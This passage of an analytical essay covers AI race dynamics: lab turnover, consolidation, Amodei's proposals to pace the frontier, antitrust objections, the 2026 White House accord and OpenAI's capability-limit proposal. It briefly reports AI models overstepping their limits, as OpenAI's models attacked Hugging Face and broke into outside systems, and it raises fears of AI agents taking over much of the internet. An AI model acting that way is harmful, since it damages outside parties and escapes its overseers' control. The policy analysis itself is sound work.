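One argument that turnover makes the race more dangerous is that new labs have less to lose. Anthropic has tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to protect, while a new lab may have only its investors' money and a chance of winning. Gan's model partly supports this argument. When the prize is as large as the business each lab already has, labs put 8% of their computing into research and the risk is 49%. When the prize is nine times as large as that business, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. But all the labs in a given race are equally rich, so the model doesn't show what one lab with little to lose would do if its rivals had much more.

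A failing lab may behave like a new one. If it has three months of cash left, a two-month safety test could put it out of business, while a lawsuit over a harmful model would come too late to deter it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence.

New labs entering the race can also leave researchers less time to study each model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities improve twice as fast, researchers can use the systems at each level for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. They then know less about safety at every later level, even if no lab has deliberately cut its safety work.

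There is only modest evidence that failing labs become more reckless. When Inflection, 01.AI and Baichuan fell behind, they changed their business instead of rushing to build one last frontier model, probably because they could no longer afford to. The most serious known incidents of 2026 came from rich companies. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. But rich labs also have the models most capable of such attacks, so these incidents don't prove that a weaker lab would have been more careful with the same models.

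xAI is a better example of how turnover can harm safety, since it lost nearly all its founders and seemed to have no meaningful safety team afterwards. But it had SpaceX's money behind it, so a lack of money can't explain this.

### Would fewer labs be safer?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. When a lab leaves the race, one fewer party has to agree to any pact, and the leader may end up further ahead, which lets it be more careful. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make a similar argument about countries. If export controls keep AI chips in fewer places, fewer governments need to help monitor them.

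Not every exit has these effects. Inflection's exit, for example, strengthened Microsoft, a much larger competitor. In the model, the runner-up's exit would be the most useful, but most of the labs that have left since 2022 were further behind and put less pressure on the leader.

Taken to its limit, the argument for fewer labs favours a monopoly. Setting *N* to 1 in Gan's formula gives a threshold of 0.25%, the same as under the common rule, because a single lab would have nobody to beat and would go slowly of its own accord. But the calculation counts only the labs' own future profits. It leaves out what customers would pay and what a company might do with the world's only superhuman AI. The main objection to a monopoly is the power it would give that company, so the calculation can't settle whether one lab is better than five.

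A common rule could slow five labs without merging them, so it is a better solution than consolidation if the labs can agree on one and newcomers have to follow it. Four episodes since January 2025 give some idea of how likely those conditions are to be met.

### How did Americans react to DeepSeek R1?

The release of DeepSeek's R1 comes closest to an experiment in what happens when a close rival suddenly appears. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would bring forward some releases. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued it made chip controls more important.

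The official line hardened over the next two months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. In March, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But not all of this was a reaction to R1. Trump had signed an order to remove barriers to American AI leadership on January 23, several days before R1 shook the stock market, and his party had promised such a change during the election campaign.

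Labs also showed some signs of becoming less careful. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from several months for GPT-4. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause makes one lab's precautions depend on another's, much as in the race model. Neither change can be attributed to DeepSeek alone, because OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI.

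Abiri thinks giving up safety rules for speed is a bad trade even for a country that wants to win the AI race. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained from deregulation won't last long. This is a good argument if a lead's only value is the sales it brings, but it is weaker if AI soon does most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of disappearing.

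DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, and no international agreement required it to test R1 before publishing the weights. American labs had good reason to think that their restraint wouldn't slow DeepSeek down.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for labs to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of new AI and because he saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning to every lab. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents might take over much of the internet.

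Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Labs in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Similarly, in Gan's scenario, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

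The second step would cover a new American lab only if the agreement became law or the lab chose to join. A Chinese lab would have no obligations until the third step, which Amodei expected to be difficult. In the meantime he wanted to keep the American lead, and in November he again called for "holding the line on export controls". His plan relies on chip controls to hold back the labs it doesn't bind, but Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind despite those controls.

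Altman and Musk responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but agreeing was legally risky. The Sherman Act, an American competition law, bars rivals from agreeing to restrict output. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some lawyers think a coordinated pause would count as such an agreement. Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs or at least permit them to cooperate. Two senators had introduced a bill in July to exempt some safety work.

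OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, didn't expect to need an exemption, because airlines already share sensitive safety information. That comparison works for incident reports and test results, but it doesn't help much with a speed limit, since airlines can't agree to run fewer flights.

### Is a safety pact a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the plan "a cartel by another name" and accused the dominant labs of using fear to write rules for everyone else. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the two could protect them from new competitors. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to Amodei setting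 the pace because Anthropic is currently winning.

All these critics have a point, though Gomez has a stake in the argument because Cohere competes with the labs he accuses. The danger they describe is real even if Amodei is sincere. A group of labs that decides how fast everyone may develop AI could set the limit just above what its own models can do, or demand tests that only a rich company can afford. Customers would have fewer companies to choose from, and a government would depend on a few executives for its most important technology.

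The objection is strongest against a private agreement. A law could apply only above a certain level of capability or spending, so small labs could enter freely and face the rules once they became dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, would require only the top labs to accept audits. This answers part of Gomez's complaint, but a lab could come quite close to the frontier before anyone had to inspect it.

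In November, Amodei (2026) moved further towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a complete pause because he thought it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A law of this kind would apply equally to new and old American labs, which a pact can't do unless the newcomers agree. But in September, Senate majority leader John Thune had doubted that Congress could pass anything soon.

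### The accord covers six companies

The White House chose voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee.

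According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open.

The White House said on December 3 that six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The list of companies now names SpaceX where the accord had named xAI. This is a small but useful sign of stability because a parent company has taken on its lab's promise, which SpaceX never did with the Seoul commitments.

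The accord binds only its signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models, didn't sign, and neither did Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot or newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to change the incentive to race. Audits might persuade labs to do more safety research. In Gan's scenario, raising that research's share of computing from 5% to 25% cuts the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing faster. That would be a large benefit for a voluntary scheme, but the same increase under a common rule would cut the risk to 4%.

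### Waiting at an agreed limit

OpenAI's proposal of November 30 deals with speed more directly. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

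Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that using it as a measure would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

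A new lab or a foreign one would again be bound only if it joined. A limit on capability has the advantage that labs far below it don't need to sign. But other labs could catch up while the leaders wait at the limit. In a year, a Chinese lab seven months behind could reach it too, even at a somewhat slower pace than before. The pact would then need another member, from a country with no duty to join. If the talks failed, the race would resume with no lab ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the top lab takes no precautions at all when it has no lead.

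Members would also have to trust one another's measurements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals see a lab's internal progress only after a delay, as happens when companies keep their best models private. Gan cites research by Fudenberg and Koh finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The earlier result that information raises risk applies when labs have no agreement, because knowing that a rival is close tempts a lab to cut corners. Once labs have agreed to wait, each needs to know that its rivals are waiting too.

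Foreign labs' chips are probably easier to monitor than the labs themselves. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Counting would still work well despite turnover, because the chips stay in the building when one lab closes and another rents them. Proving what the chips are doing is harder. Labs might divide a forbidden training run among several sites with a few thousand chips each, and most technical methods for detecting this need years of development. Inspectors would have to watch even fairly small sites to catch a run like the one that produced DeepSeek's V3.

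### What would settle the argument?

The models disagree less with each other than the people do, and better data could answer several of the questions that divide them.

| What to observe | If turnover raises the risk | If it makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time after a new rival catches up | Falls at the leading labs | Stays about the same |
| Serious incidents among labs with equally capable models | More common at new or failing labs | Equally common at established labs |
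| Safety staff and testing after labs merge or exit | Increase at the labs that remain | Don't change |
| A lab outside a pact overtakes its members | The members relax their limits | The members keep them, or the newcomer joins |

Testing time is the easiest to measure, now that Anthropic and OpenAI have outside evaluators working inside the companies. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 would have been a good test. Comparing how long each American lab tested its models before and after that release would show more than the labs' public statements, but the comparison would have to account for models becoming more dangerous, which gives labs a separate reason to test for longer.

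Incidents are harder to compare because a small lab may not notice, or may not report, that its model has broken into another company's system. A lab with no reported incidents may still have had some. Evaluators would need to run the same tests on models of similar ability from labs in different financial positions.

The dispute over consolidation needs separate evidence, because a merger could make the race safer and still give one company too much power. Gomez's complaint will look stronger if a pact's standards cost a new lab many times more, relative to its revenue, than they cost Anthropic or Google, and weaker if small labs can meet the standards cheaply and still reach the frontier.

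No pact on speed exists, so nobody has yet seen a lab outside one overtake its members. Xiaomi, Discovery Loop and Thinking Machines Lab could each become such a lab, and none has signed the accord.
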